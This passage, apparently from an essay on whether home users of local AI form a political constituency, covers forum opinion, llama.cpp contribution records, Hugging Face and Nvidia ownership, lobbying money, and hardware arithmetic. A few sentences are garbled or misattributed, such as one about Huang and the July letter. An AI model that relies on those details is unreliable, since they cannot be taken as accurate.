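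In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, published on September 24, the technical blogger Xe Iaso (2026) goes through Anthropic's reply to the July letter. In that reply, Anthropic denied ever seeking a ban and called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Iaso argues that a policy that amounts to a ban should be called one. Masnick had argued in July that Anthropic just wanted to ban everything that made the models good. The proposed crackdown on distillation may matter most to someone with an ordinary computer, because it could affect the supply of good small models.

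Iaso's post is good evidence that an individual could reach the industry's conclusion without representing any organization, but it is weak evidence about hobbyists in general. Iaso drafted it in late July, warned readers that the facts had since changed, and put it on a side blog for pieces that weren't good enough for the main one.

Other people want open weights but don't want to run models at home. In *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, the journalist and programmer Micah Lee (2026) tells readers that they cannot trust OpenAI or Anthropic with their data, and that they can use open-weight models through other providers without an expensive computer. The screenshot at the top of the post shows one such service, Maple, running an uncensored version of a DeepSeek model. Lee shares the forum's concerns about privacy and refusals but addresses them with hosted inference.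 Open weights therefore benefit people besides hobbyists, which helps the case for open weights but makes hobbyists less distinctive as a constituency.

Some hobbyists have started to make the same distinction between open and local AI, with less enthusiasm. In *local ai comes from china and fits on a consumer gpu* (2026), a blogger with a gaming laptop complains that "open" and "hostable" have turned out to differ. Kimi K3, the most discussed open model of the summer, needed roughly 60 times the laptop's video memory. The blogger calls AI that runs only in a data center "a subscription with extra steps". The blog post *Open-weights AI models have become good enough* (2026) is much more positive about the models but also says that the average hobbyist had no usable way to run the large ones.

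Setup has become easier, but it is still not simple. Prakash (2026), in *Local AI Weekly #11*, wrote in November that running AI locally had long felt like a weekend project but that the tools were now maturing. One of them, whichllm, inspects a computer and ranks the models that will fit on it. But according to The Lurk Report's *local llms are ready for real work*, a newsletter piece about r/LocalLLaMA, local users still had to make many choices that users of a hosted service never see. When something went wrong, they often could not tell whether the problem was the model or their own settings.

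Combining local and remote models also remains a sensible option. The blog post *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good* describes a setup that runs small models on a gaming laptop and sends other questions to remote ones.

### Hobbyists who disagree

The sharpest dissent targets particular companies. In *Do you host your own ML / AI / LLM?*, a thread on the Reddit-like network Lemmy, one commenter calls Ollama a leech. The commenter complains that Ollama was adding closed code and links to cloud models to its program, and that it took attention from the developers of llama.cpp "without contributing a single dime". The commenter also claims that everyone in the local-model community hates the company, which is surely an exaggeration, given how many people use its software. Ollama was one of the signatories of the July letter that seemed closest to hobbyists, but at least one hobbyist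 would not have wanted the company's signature to represent them.

Others want more openness than the firms do. In September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators at every frontier company. Jake Gold replied with an open letter telling Amodei to open the weights if he meant it, and to campaign for a different law. Moskovitz (2026) shared the letter on Mastodon. Gold may not be a hobbyist, but his demand appeals to a sentiment already present on r/LocalLLaMA, where users in one of the main threads on open-source AI argued that all AI should be open. Google and OpenAI could hardly sign Gold's letter, but they could sign the July one because it left them free to keep their best models closed.

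Some people who write open-source software in their spare time don't want AI around at all. Zorz (2026) reported in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* that the moderators of r/opensource, a general forum, barred AI projects in October 2026. An advocate who says "the open-source community" supports open models is grouping together people who strongly disagree.

Hobbyists who think companies should withhold some weights for safety are much harder to find. Lee and colleagues quote no forum member who argues for this. Such hobbyists may be rare, but a forum about running downloaded models is also unlikely to attract them. People who consider the largest releases reckless have little reason to join, and those who do may keep quiet. Nobody can tell from the forum how many people run a small model at home but would accept limits on much larger ones.

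### How many people, and which ones

The audience for local AI has grown quickly. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (2024) placed r/LocalLLaMA among the largest 5% of Reddit's forums, and by April 2025 the forum was in the top 1%. A separate forum, r/LocalLLM, had about 279,000 members in late 2026, some 182,000 of whom had joined within a year, according to The Hive Index's *About r/LocalLLM*. It gained 7,000 members in January 2026 and 23,000 in November.

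A membership count is a poor measure of a constituency. Subscribing to a forum takes one click, and the count includes people who never came back. Many people subscribe to both forums, so adding the two counts would include them twice. Even active members may not do much. In the threads that Lee and colleagues sampled, at least half of the 5,647 commenters wrote only one comment.

SlashData's figures imply that there are a little under five million purely hobbyist programmers worldwide. The 61,408 people who commented on r/LocalLLaMA in nearly two years equal about 1% of that number. The share of hobbyists who comment there must be lower, because many of the commenters were not purely hobbyists. The forum is open to casual users, enthusiasts and people who work in the industry. Reddit lets users attach a label to their names, which could help to tell these groups apart, but 99% of users on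 r/LocalLLaMA had none.

Popular posts can come from people with a large professional stake in the subject. AI Signal (2026), a digest of AI discussions, listed one such post among the forum's notable posts that April. The poster ran cloud infrastructure with about a thousand installations of OpenClaw, a program for AI agents, and had interviewed engineers and founders about it. This post is as much a part of the forum's opinion as one by a retiree with a gaming computer, and a researcher who doesn't know who wrote the comments cannot tell the two apart.

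Growth may also be changing the forum. 0dev's *Community Reflection on r/LocalLLaMA's Shift from Niche Subreddit to Mainstream AI Hub* discusses a popular post that asked newcomers to avoid low-effort political outrage and repetitive debates. The post was closer to a request for better manners than a ban on politics, but it suggests at least some established members would rather keep the forum technical.

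Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the public. Discussion on r/LocalLLaMA is also in English, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where people who run them at home have their own Chinese-language forums. The Finnish speaker who could find only one suitable model wrote about it in English. Someone with the same problem who doesn't write English would not appear in this evidence. In a related community, r/opensource, new rules also shut out people who maintain software alone and people who don't speak English, according to Zorz.

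## What code records show about who builds local AI tools

The best evidence on who keeps local AI running comes from llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary computers. Forum opinions do not show this, because hobbyists who post may never write code. Individual contributors did most of the recorded work on llama.cpp in 2023. By early 2026 their share had fallen to about 30%, and the core team worked for Hugging Face, which Nvidia has since agreed to buy.

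### How llama.cpp made home use practical

When Meta released its first LLaMA models in early 2023, its code for running them was written for Nvidia graphics cards, and a powerful enough card cost $1,599 or more. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which ran the same models on a computer's main processor and ordinary memory.

To produce each token, a computer has to move billions of weights from memory to the processor. On a home machine this often takes longer than the arithmetic, so a processor that is slow at arithmetic is less of a handicap. Gerganov also reduced the amount of data to read by quantizing the weights to 4 bits. At 16 bits each, 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes, more memory than many laptops have free. At 4 bits they take up about 3.5 gigabytes, a quarter as much to read for every token.

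Gerganov wrote the first version of llama.cpp in an evening and wrote in the instructions that he had "no idea if it works correctly". It did work, and Willison (2026) recalls in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* running the 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop one night and the 13-billion-parameter model the next morning. Ollama and LM Studio, which both signed the July letter, rely on llama.cpp to run models, so many people use it without knowing its name.

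### Three years of contributions

Anyone can propose a change to llama.cpp on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines the 7,681 changes merged between March 2023 and March 2026. The researchers used the files each change touched to determine whether it concerned a type of hardware, a particular model, the conversion of model files or something else. To identify each contributor's employer, they first checked who belonged to the project's own GitHub organization, then looked at e-mail addresses and the employers people named in their profiles. If none of these identified an employer, they marked it as unknown.

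Individual contributors' share of merged changes fell from roughly 65% in the earliest quarters to about 30% by 2026. Company staff and the core team made up the difference. The number of changes from individuals may still have held steady or grown, with other people's contributions growing faster.

The categories also don't cleanly separate hobbyists from professionals. A volunteer who joins the project's organization counts as core team. One core contributor, now an engineer at Hugging Face, describes discovering llama.cpp in early 2023 as a final-year student (Hugging Face, 2026). Someone like this can start as an amateur and later be counted as a professional. An engineer at a large firm who leaves the profile blank may count as unknown. Even a named employer can mislead. Aaron Teo of IBM works on support for IBM's mainframes, but the researchers could not establish how that arrangement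 came about. Teo attributes it to llama.cpp treating ordinary processors as first-class hardware.

Counting changes gives a corrected typo the same weight as a month's work to support a new chip. It also omits code review, which probably takes up much of the core team's time and gives it much of its influence. The fall from 65% to 30% is therefore good evidence that the work has become more professional, but weaker evidence about who decides the project's direction.

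### Unpaid work for chip makers

By March 2026 llama.cpp had 17 backends, which are sets of code for particular kinds of hardware. The table shows the four busiest backends that each support a single manufacturer's hardware. The last column is each backend's share of downloads from the project's GitHub page, which doesn't count people who get llama.cpp inside another program.

| Backend | Manufacturer | Merged changes | Share of downloads |
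|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Nvidia | About 800 | 24.3% |
| Metal | Apple | About 420 | 8.7% |
| SYCL | Intel | About 280 | 4.5% |
| CANN | Huawei | About 130 | 6.3% |

Nvidia's engineers did only a small part of the work on the CUDA backend. The most active individual was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who contributed in a personal capacity. This researcher and the core team were, in effect, improving Nvidia's product for free, though everyone who already owned an Nvidia card also benefited. Nvidia's competitors AMD and Moore Threads, a Chinese company, benefited too, because they could reuse most of the work by adding thin layers of code that translate CUDA's instructions for their own cards.

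Vulkan is a standard for programming graphics cards from any manufacturer. Nvidia's engineers did almost none of the work on llama.cpp's Vulkan backend before late 2024, but about half of it by 2026. One of their changes added support for a feature that only Nvidia's cards have, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all manufacturers could follow. Lee, Li and Widder see this as a dominant company steering the open alternative toward its own hardware.

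That may be right, but a more ordinary explanation is that engineers usually start with the hardware their employer sells. Making Nvidia's cards faster also does not by itself make other companies' cards slower. The evidence of steering would be clearer if work on other cards had stalled, or if the shared code had come to depend on Nvidia's feature, but a count of changes cannot show whether either happened.

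People with no suitable graphics card have more reason to feel neglected. The project's guidelines call for contributors to support ordinary processors first, but changes for graphics cards and other accelerators have outnumbered those for ordinary processors in every quarter since the first.

### Unpaid work for model makers

Companies that publish models contribute even less. llama.cpp needs new code to load and run each new model design. The program started with one family of models and supported 104 by March 2026. Chinese companies had made 36 of them, twice as many as the large American technology companies.

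Among the 69 model families with at least five merged changes, the median number of changes from the model's own maker was zero. Makers did 6.7% of this work overall, while the core team did 34.4% and community members of unknown affiliation did 30.2%. Only seven companies had contributed any changes to support their own models, and the five that contributed more than two all had some particular tie to the project. Liquid AI, for example, makes very small models and recommends llama.cpp for running them.

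The paper contrasts the model makers' figure of zero with a median of 40 changes per hardware backend, which its discussion credits to the chip makers. But the 40 includes everyone's changes, so the two numbers are not comparable. Counting everyone's changes in both cases gives a fair comparison of 40 per backend to 5 per model family. Hardware needs more upkeep than models, but the CUDA backend shows that the manufacturer does not necessarily provide it.

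The zero supports what forum members said about Meta, that companies save money when outsiders build the tools. Some model makers may not care whether their models run at home, since they earn their money from hosted inference.

### The move to Hugging Face

In June 2023 Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, to support the project. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross invested through their program AI Grant, using a SAFE, a contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares in a later funding round. Their SAFE guaranteed them terms as good as any later investor's, but it set no maximum price for the shares and gave no discount.

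Lee, Li and Widder argue that this paid for some years of independence but created no lasting way to fund maintenance. They add that investors with such a contract can be in a weak position when a larger company mainly hires the team, because much of the money may go to the team's pay instead of to buying shares. That helps explain why a takeover was easy, but not why the team wanted one or what alternatives it had.

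By then the project and Hugging Face were already close. Hugging Face's engineers had contributed the script that converts models from the site's usual format into GGUF, the format llama.cpp reads. They also added an option to load models directly from the site.

Gerganov and the core team became full-time employees of Hugging Face, a move the two sides announced on February 20, 2026, and presented as a way to secure long-term support for local AI. The program and its underlying library, ggml, stayed open source under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the code.

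The researchers worry more about the steps between publishing a model and running it than about its license. A typical user finds a model on Hugging Face, where it is described according to the site's conventions. The user converts it with a script from Hugging Face's engineers, or downloads a version someone else has converted, and loads it into a program whose maintainers Hugging Face employs. The researchers say the company is approaching what the sociologist Michel Callon called an "obligatory passage point", a point everyone has to go through. They argue that it can shape local AI through defaults, such as which site the program loads models from and whose models work first, though they don't accuse it of keeping anyone out.

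The case for the move is also strong. The maintainers have salaries, and the project no longer depends on the savings of a tiny company. The license has not changed, so anyone who dislikes Hugging Face's decisions can copy the code and develop it separately. Willison hoped that closer ties to Transformers, Hugging Face's library for working with models, would make new models compatible with llama.cpp as soon as they come out. That would spare volunteers much of the work that model makers now leave to them. He also welcomed the prospect of better packaging, which the project had mostly left to Ollama and LM Studio. Work has continued, and in November the team released its first numbered major version. *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (Bevenius, 2026) describes it as running on everything from consumer machines to enterprise servers.

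The right to copy the code is less useful, though, if most of the people who understand it work for the same company. Hugging Face has also hired from other projects. In September it announced that it had hired Jun Kim, who created and maintains oMLX, a tool based on Apple's framework for local AI (Hugging Face, 2026).

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD, which compete with one another, all took part in Hugging Face's $235 million funding round in 2023. Hugging Face reportedly turned down a further $500 million from Nvidia so that no single investor would dominate. Lee, Li and Widder thought its power depended on this neutrality, because competitors could treat the site as shared infrastructure. In September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion.

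In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to every model maker, would not require Nvidia hardware, and would keep supporting other companies' chips. Huang also mentioned there having coauthored the July letter. In October, Stan (2026) wrote in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control over a key distribution point for AI. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), the companies still expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 and have set aside up to $1 billion to retain employees.

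If they complete the deal, llama.cpp's maintainers will work for Nvidia, which sells the most popular hardware for running the program. Huang's promises would let a hobbyist with an AMD card keep using it, but the maintainers could still put Nvidia's cards first when time is short.

### What individuals do on model hubs

Longpre and colleagues found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models from unaffiliated individuals had more than doubled since 2022. They also found that loosely organized communities adapt companies' models, and that people sometimes use the adapted versions more than the originals.

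Only a small part of this activity reaches many people. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which 1% of the models on the site drew 99% of the downloads. If that still holds, nearly all downloads go to the top 1% of the site's more than 3 million models. That is still more than 30,000 models, which leaves plenty of room for amateurs. But the popularity of three repackaging accounts shows that much of the adaptation people rely on can come from very few accounts.

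The research that Linåker and colleagues review also describes users of the site as "nomadic", gathering around a new model and then leaving for the next one. Most who discuss a model want documentation, support or wider access, and few help to improve it. A traditional open-source project tends to build up a stable group of contributors who know each other and make decisions together. Such a group would be a better start for a political organization than the site's nomadic users.

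### Whether the work gives hobbyists leverage

Firms rely on unpaid work, and that could give hobbyists some leverage. If the contributors of unknown affiliation stopped adding support for new models to llama.cpp, the core team would have to do far more of that work or leave some models unsupported.

But such a strike would hurt hobbyists first, because they want to run the models at home. It would hardly affect a company that earns its money from hosted inference. Among firms, Ollama, LM Studio and the makers of small models would lose the most, and they are already the closest to hobbyists. The core maintainers could apply much more pressure and would be credible spokespeople for home users, but they now have an employer with its own interests.

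The shared tools also give hobbyists political interests that are easy to miss in a debate over whether companies may publish weights. Lee, Li and Widder want the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate how much local AI depends on particular formats and vendors, and want public money to maintain the software. The signatories of the July letter also asked for investment in shared tools, which firms and hobbyists could campaign for together.

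They would find it harder to agree on the researchers' other proposal, which would require anyone releasing a model above a certain size to supply conversion scripts and tested code for at least one backend other than CUDA. Hobbyists would get working software without having to write it, but companies would take on a new duty and might publish fewer models as a result. The size threshold also suits hobbyists poorly, since they are least able to run the largest models.

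## What lobbying and membership records show about political organization

Hobbyists must act together to use whatever leverage their unpaid code gives them. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why groups like theirs seldom do. When a group gets a law changed, everyone in it benefits, including the people who did nothing. Each member is therefore better off leaving the work to somebody else, and in a large group where nobody has much at stake, nearly everyone does. Small groups whose members have a lot at stake organize more readily, because one member may gain enough to cover the whole cost of lobbying.

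### Olson's argument in numbers

A hypothetical rule would cost 500,000 hobbyists $200 a year each and ten firms $10 million a year each, for a total of $100 million a year in each group. A lobbyist would charge $500,000 for a year's work and make the rule 10 percentage points less likely to pass.

The lobbyist's work is worth $1 million to a single firm in the first year alone, a tenth of the $10 million total, so the firm gains by hiring the lobbyist even if the other nine pay nothing. The same work is worth $20 to a single hobbyist, so no hobbyist would pay $500,000 for it alone.

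The hobbyists could split the bill at $1 each, which would be a bargain, but a hobbyist who doesn't pay gets practically the same benefit as one who does. If every dollar contributes equally to the lobbyist's effect, one dollar makes the rule 0.00002 percentage points less likely, which is worth less than a hundredth of a cent to the person who gave it.

Large groups do sometimes organize, and Olson's main explanation was that they sell their members something besides lobbying. A farmers' association offers cheap insurance, or a medical society publishes a journal, and the dues also pay for lobbying. Some unions could make membership a condition of the job. Later writers added that founders may start a group for the salary or reputation, and that wealthy patrons may pay for one that its members would not fund themselves.

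People also act from conviction, which Olson's theory explains poorly. In January 2012, Wikipedia closed its English site for a day to protest two copyright bills. Millions of people complained to Congress, and congressional leaders shelved the bills within days. Complaining took almost no effort, and websites with huge audiences, including Google and Reddit, told people when and how to do it.

Many of the volunteers who write code for llama.cpp benefit directly from their work, so they don't contradict Olson as much as they may seem to. Someone who adds support for an unusual graphics card can then use that card, whereas someone who spends a day in a legislator's office gets only what the other 499,999 get too.

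### What firms and investors spend

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) spent $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and had reported another $1.49 million by August 2025 (Alamalhodaei, 2025, *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*). The 2025 figure was slightly more than the venture capital industry's trade association had spent. The world's roughly five million purely hobbyist programmers could have matched the firm's 2024 total by giving 36 cents each, but collecting the money would be difficult.

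Meta lobbies on a much larger scale. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that Meta spent nearly $6 million in the second quarter of 2026 and had 86 lobbyists. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent about as much in the third quarter, more than any other large technology firm. Nvidia spent $1.25 million in the second quarter, and four years earlier it had no federal lobbyists.

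These totals cover everything a company lobbies about. According to Issue One, Meta was also trying to get legal immunity written into a children's safety bill, so the totals don't show how much it spent on open weights. The reviews also count spending differently. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million.

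Lobbying budgets probably understate a16z's influence. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call the firm before any other outsider about decisions that could affect technology companies' AI plans. Marc Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang sit on a White House advisory council.

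Campaign money is larger still. A super PAC is a political committee that can legally raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of these committees, launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation of AI and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Molly White, a writer who tracks political money through her project Citation Needed, counted $75.1 million raised by the network's four committees, so the two investors supplied about two-thirds of it.

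The network itself gave a much higher total in April, saying that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

Olson's theory fits this well, but Leading the Future is a poor example of a lobby for open weights. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, and OpenAI sells mostly closed models. a16z also funds other causes, and put $47.5 million into Fairshake, a super PAC for the crypto industry, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. Meta set aside $65 million to elect AI-friendly state officials, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

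The spending achieved less than the donors hoped. In the November 2026 elections, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In a New York primary in June, the network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, coauthor of a state AI safety law. Bores lost, but to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

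Stan writes that on the same night in November, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Large groups of ordinary people can therefore defeat a rich industry. It helps that voting takes little effort and that a data center's neighbors all live in the same place. Hobbyists are scattered across every district and would struggle to change the result in any one of them.

### The Little Tech associations

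Startups have a milder version of the hobbyists' problem. A company of five people has no time for hearings and would benefit from another startup's lobbying without doing any itself. An investor with shares in hundreds of startups can solve this problem because it collects part of what each one gains from a better law. It is therefore in the position of the $10 million firm in the example, even if no single startup is.

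The American Innovators Network, which launched in April 2025, follows this pattern. Its launch statement names as partners a16z, Y Combinator, and the startups Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph. a16z had invested in all three startups. Axios reported that the executive director, Vanessa Day, once advised Paul Ryan, the former Republican speaker of the House, and that the group planned from the start to register as a lobbyist and work on both state and federal policy. VPAP's *American Innovators Network*, a page of state lobbying data, shows that the group had a lobbyist in Virginia on February 21, 2025, weeks before its public launch.

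The network says it speaks for "startups, entrepreneurs, and risk-takers". Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, was more specific in the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025), where he said that Little Tech could be as small as "a founder and an engineer" and also includes later-stage companies with their own lawyers. All of these, including the smallest, are businesses that hope to sell something.

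The Little Tech Association is newer and has a wider base. It became known in July 2026, when the Trump administration seemed to be considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Nearly 200 startups wrote to the president and other officials opposing a ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The signatories included Y Combinator, already a partner in the other network, and Proton, a privacy company. One member, Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle, predicted that a ban would instantly put hundreds of companies out of business. A threat like that gives each company a reason to sign, and perhaps to pay dues, whatever the others do.

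By October the Little Tech Association had more than 240 members in the United States and Europe. Its cofounder and executive director, Harry Godfrey, told Lawson that little tech founded and funds it (*Harry Godfrey (Little Tech Association)*, 2026). Lawson works for the browser company Vivaldi, which is a member. Godfrey also complained about organizations that claim to represent startups but depend on the largest technology companies for money, and argued that they go quiet when startups want tougher competition policy.

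Godfrey's complaint is a good example of what Saward calls reading back. Startups can do this in public because they now have a director, a member list and an office that journalists can call. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quotes the association's letter, which also asked for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide". Most hobbyists would probably agree, since many of the best models they can download are Chinese. But Godfrey invited listeners to join if they were part of a startup or a growing technology company, so the invitation didn't cover hobbyists with a graphics card and a day job elsewhere.

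### What hobbyists have of their own

Hobbyists meet on forums such as r/LocalLLaMA, on the discussion pages of code projects, and on chat servers, many of which belong to companies that make the tools they use, including Ollama and LM Studio. News spreads quickly in these places, and a call to action could spread just as quickly.

Reddit forums are badly suited to representing their members. Their moderators are unpaid volunteers whom the members don't elect. When r/opensource barred AI projects in October, the people whose projects disappeared could protest or leave but could not vote the moderators out. A moderator who testified to a legislature would have no mandate from the members and no travel budget.

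The moderators also depend on the company that owns the site. In June 2023 thousands of Reddit forums closed temporarily to protest new charges for outside programs that used the site's data. Volunteers organized this political action in a few weeks. Reddit kept the charges and warned moderators that it could replace them if they did not reopen their forums.

The closest thing to a petition in the fight over SB 1047 was an open letter with 228 listed names, of which perhaps five belonged to hobbyists. Hobbyists could sign the letter, but they had not organized it.

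Hobbyists may have an association or a registered lobbyist somewhere. Issue One and POGO reviewed the filings of large companies, so their figures would not include a small club with a part-time lobbyist. Ruling out such a group would require searching the federal and state lobbying registers, the lists of registered nonprofits and the main petition sites. Without that search, we can conclude only that no hobbyists' lobby was prominent in these disputes.

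### Organizations that could stand in

Several established organizations defend things that hobbyists care about. The table compares four of them by who pays and who votes.

| Organization | Main source of money | Can an individual join? | Can an individual vote for the board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Donations, many from individuals | Yes, by donating | No |
| Mozilla | Payments from search engines, mostly Google | No | No |
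| Open Source Initiative | Corporate sponsors | Yes | Has held elections for some seats |
| Linux Foundation | Corporate members | Yes, as a supporter | Not since 2016 |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is probably the best fit to represent home tinkerers. In the 1990s it represented Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish encryption code that US export rules treated as a weapon. His situation resembles that of someone who posts a modified model from home. The foundation's donors can't choose its leaders, but they can stop giving, and it had its own reasons to help Bernstein. This fits Mansbridge's selection model of representation, which can work well without a vote. But the foundation also has to divide its attention among surveillance, copyright, censorship and many other issues.

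Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has helped hobbyists directly through llamafile, a project that packs a model and llama.cpp into a single file that runs on most computers. AI News (2026) reported that Mozilla and the Linux Foundation were also among the first signatories of the July letter. Their names made the list look less like a group of companies protecting their sales. Yet Mozilla has long earned most of its income from Google, which signed the letter within days.

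The Linux Foundation is the weakest candidate for representing home tinkerers. Linux began as Linus Torvalds's student hobby, but the foundation is legally a trade association, and large companies such as Microsoft and Meta pay for seats on its board. Individual supporters could elect directors until the foundation removed that right in 2016. Many of the developers it serves started as amateurs, and the arrangement has kept Linux well funded, but it has not given amateurs a say in what the foundation tells governments.

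Only the Open Source Initiative has offered individuals anything like a vote, and its board still makes the final appointments. It is also an awkward advocate for most local AI, because its definition of open source AI excludes many of the models hobbyists run. Purists on r/LocalLLaMA might welcome it as a spokesperson, but pragmatists who are grateful for Llama would not.

### How radio amateurs organized

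Radio amateurs also tinker with technology at home, and they have had a national lobby for more than a century. Hiram Percy Maxim, an inventor in Hartford, Connecticut, founded the American Radio Relay League with Clarence Tuska in 1914. Maxim's transmitter could not reach a station about 30 miles away, so he had asked an operator in between to pass on a message. From the beginning, the league arranged relays like this across the country, a service its members needed and could not provide alone.

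In 1915 the American Radio Relay League started a magazine, *QST*, which gave people another reason to pay dues. The government closed amateur stations in 1917, when the United States entered the First World War. After the armistice, Congress considered a bill that would have put radio under the Navy's control and might have kept amateurs off the air for good. The league's president, Hiram Percy Maxim, testified against it, and the league urged members to write to Congress. The bill failed, and amateurs were transmitting again by the end of 1919.

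Licensed members elect the directors of the league's regional divisions, so they can remove the people who speak for them. Most of the more than 700,000 Americans with an amateur license are not members, as Olson would expect. The league has also failed to win passage of a bill to protect amateurs' antennas from the rules of homeowners' associations, which passed the House twice in the 2010s but never the Senate. The league is still a constituency, because it has members, money, staff and elections.

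Licensing explains much of this. Every American amateur has to pass an exam and appears in a public register, so the league knows who its potential members are. Amateurs also share a limited range of frequencies that businesses and the military want to use, which gives them a permanent reason to watch the regulator. Federal rules define an amateur as someone interested in radio "solely with a personal aim and without pecuniary interest", which keeps amateurs distinct from the radio industry. Local AI hobbyists have never been as clearly separate from their industry, because some of them consult part-time or make occasional sales.

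Local AI has almost none of these advantages. Nobody needs a license to run a model, one person's use doesn't interfere with another's, and a hobbyist can enjoy a downloaded model for years without contacting anyone. An association would also find it hard to sell the news, advice and test results that *QST* sold, because people can get them free on r/LocalLLaMA. It might offer cheap group purchases of hardware, safety-checked downloads or legal help, but someone would have to fund these before the first member joined.

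A serious threat could change this, as it did for radio amateurs after the war. A ban on downloading Chinese models would take something valuable from hobbyists and give them a common grievance. Compulsory registration of home users would probably anger them even more and would also produce the membership list an association needs.

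## What a home computer can run, and what frontier-scale releases add

A ban on open-weight models would deprive hobbyists only of what they could otherwise have used, and hardly any of them can run the largest models. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model yet when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026. Just holding it in memory would take at least 44 of the biggest gaming graphics cards. Hobbyists can still benefit from such a release, but mostly indirectly, and they would get some of those indirect benefits even if the company didn't release its largest model's weights.

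### Memory

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 4 bits, 7 billion parameters need 3.5 GB and 30 billion need 15 GB. Moonshot AI's official model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters with 4-bit weights, which need 1.4 terabytes, or 1,400 GB. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, so holding those weights would take 44 cards.

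The real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. One user's copy of Moonshot AI's release on Hugging Face has 96 files of about 17 GB each, or roughly 1.6 TB, which would fill 51 cards. Formulas like this one usually underestimate the size slightly, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and developers often keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision.

A running model also needs working memory. For a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, allows about 7 GB for a cache of intermediate results from text already processed and 2 GB for software overhead. It also assumes that the weights take 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of the theoretical 0.5. On these assumptions, a 24 GB card can run a model of about 27 billion parameters and a 32 GB card one of about 40 billion.

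The cache grows with the length of the text. Some models that reason before answering produce 20,000 tokens at a time, and Epoch estimates that the cache for that many takes up about 16 GB. That would cut the largest model that fits on a 32 GB card from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion, though there are ways to shrink the cache.

### Speed

A model that fits in memory may still be too slow to use. The computer reads weights from memory for every token it generates, so speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes the memory can deliver per second. Dividing the bandwidth by the gigabytes read per token gives an upper limit on tokens per second.

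*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, gives figures for Apple's most expensive laptops. Running a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits requires reading about 40 GB from memory for each token. The M4 Max chip reads 546 GB per second, which limits it to about 14 tokens per second. In practice, it produced 8 to 12.

Many newer models read only some of their weights for each token. In these mixture-of-experts models, most of the weights sit in separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few to use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, and it ran at 40 to 60 tokens per second on the same chip. It still took up 63 GB, because the router may pick different experts for the next token and the computer has to keep all of them in memory.

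Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or 104 billion parameters, which take up about 52 GB at 4 bits. Apple's latest laptop chip can read memory at 614 GB per second, so it could produce almost 12 tokens per second if the laptop had enough memory for the other 1.3 TB of the model. A hobbyist could leave most of the model on a solid-state drive, but a drive that reads 10 GB per second would need about five seconds for each token. An answer of 500 tokens would then take more than 40 minutes. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would shorten the wait, but probably not enough for conversation.

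### What people own

The best public data on home graphics cards come from Valve's monthly survey of people who use Steam, its online game store. The last column of the table shows roughly how large a model each card can run at 4 bits. The first three rows assume a third of the memory stays free for the cache and overhead, and the last row uses Epoch's estimate.

| Graphics memory | Share of users, July 2026 | Share of users, November 2026 | Largest model |
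|---|---|---|---|
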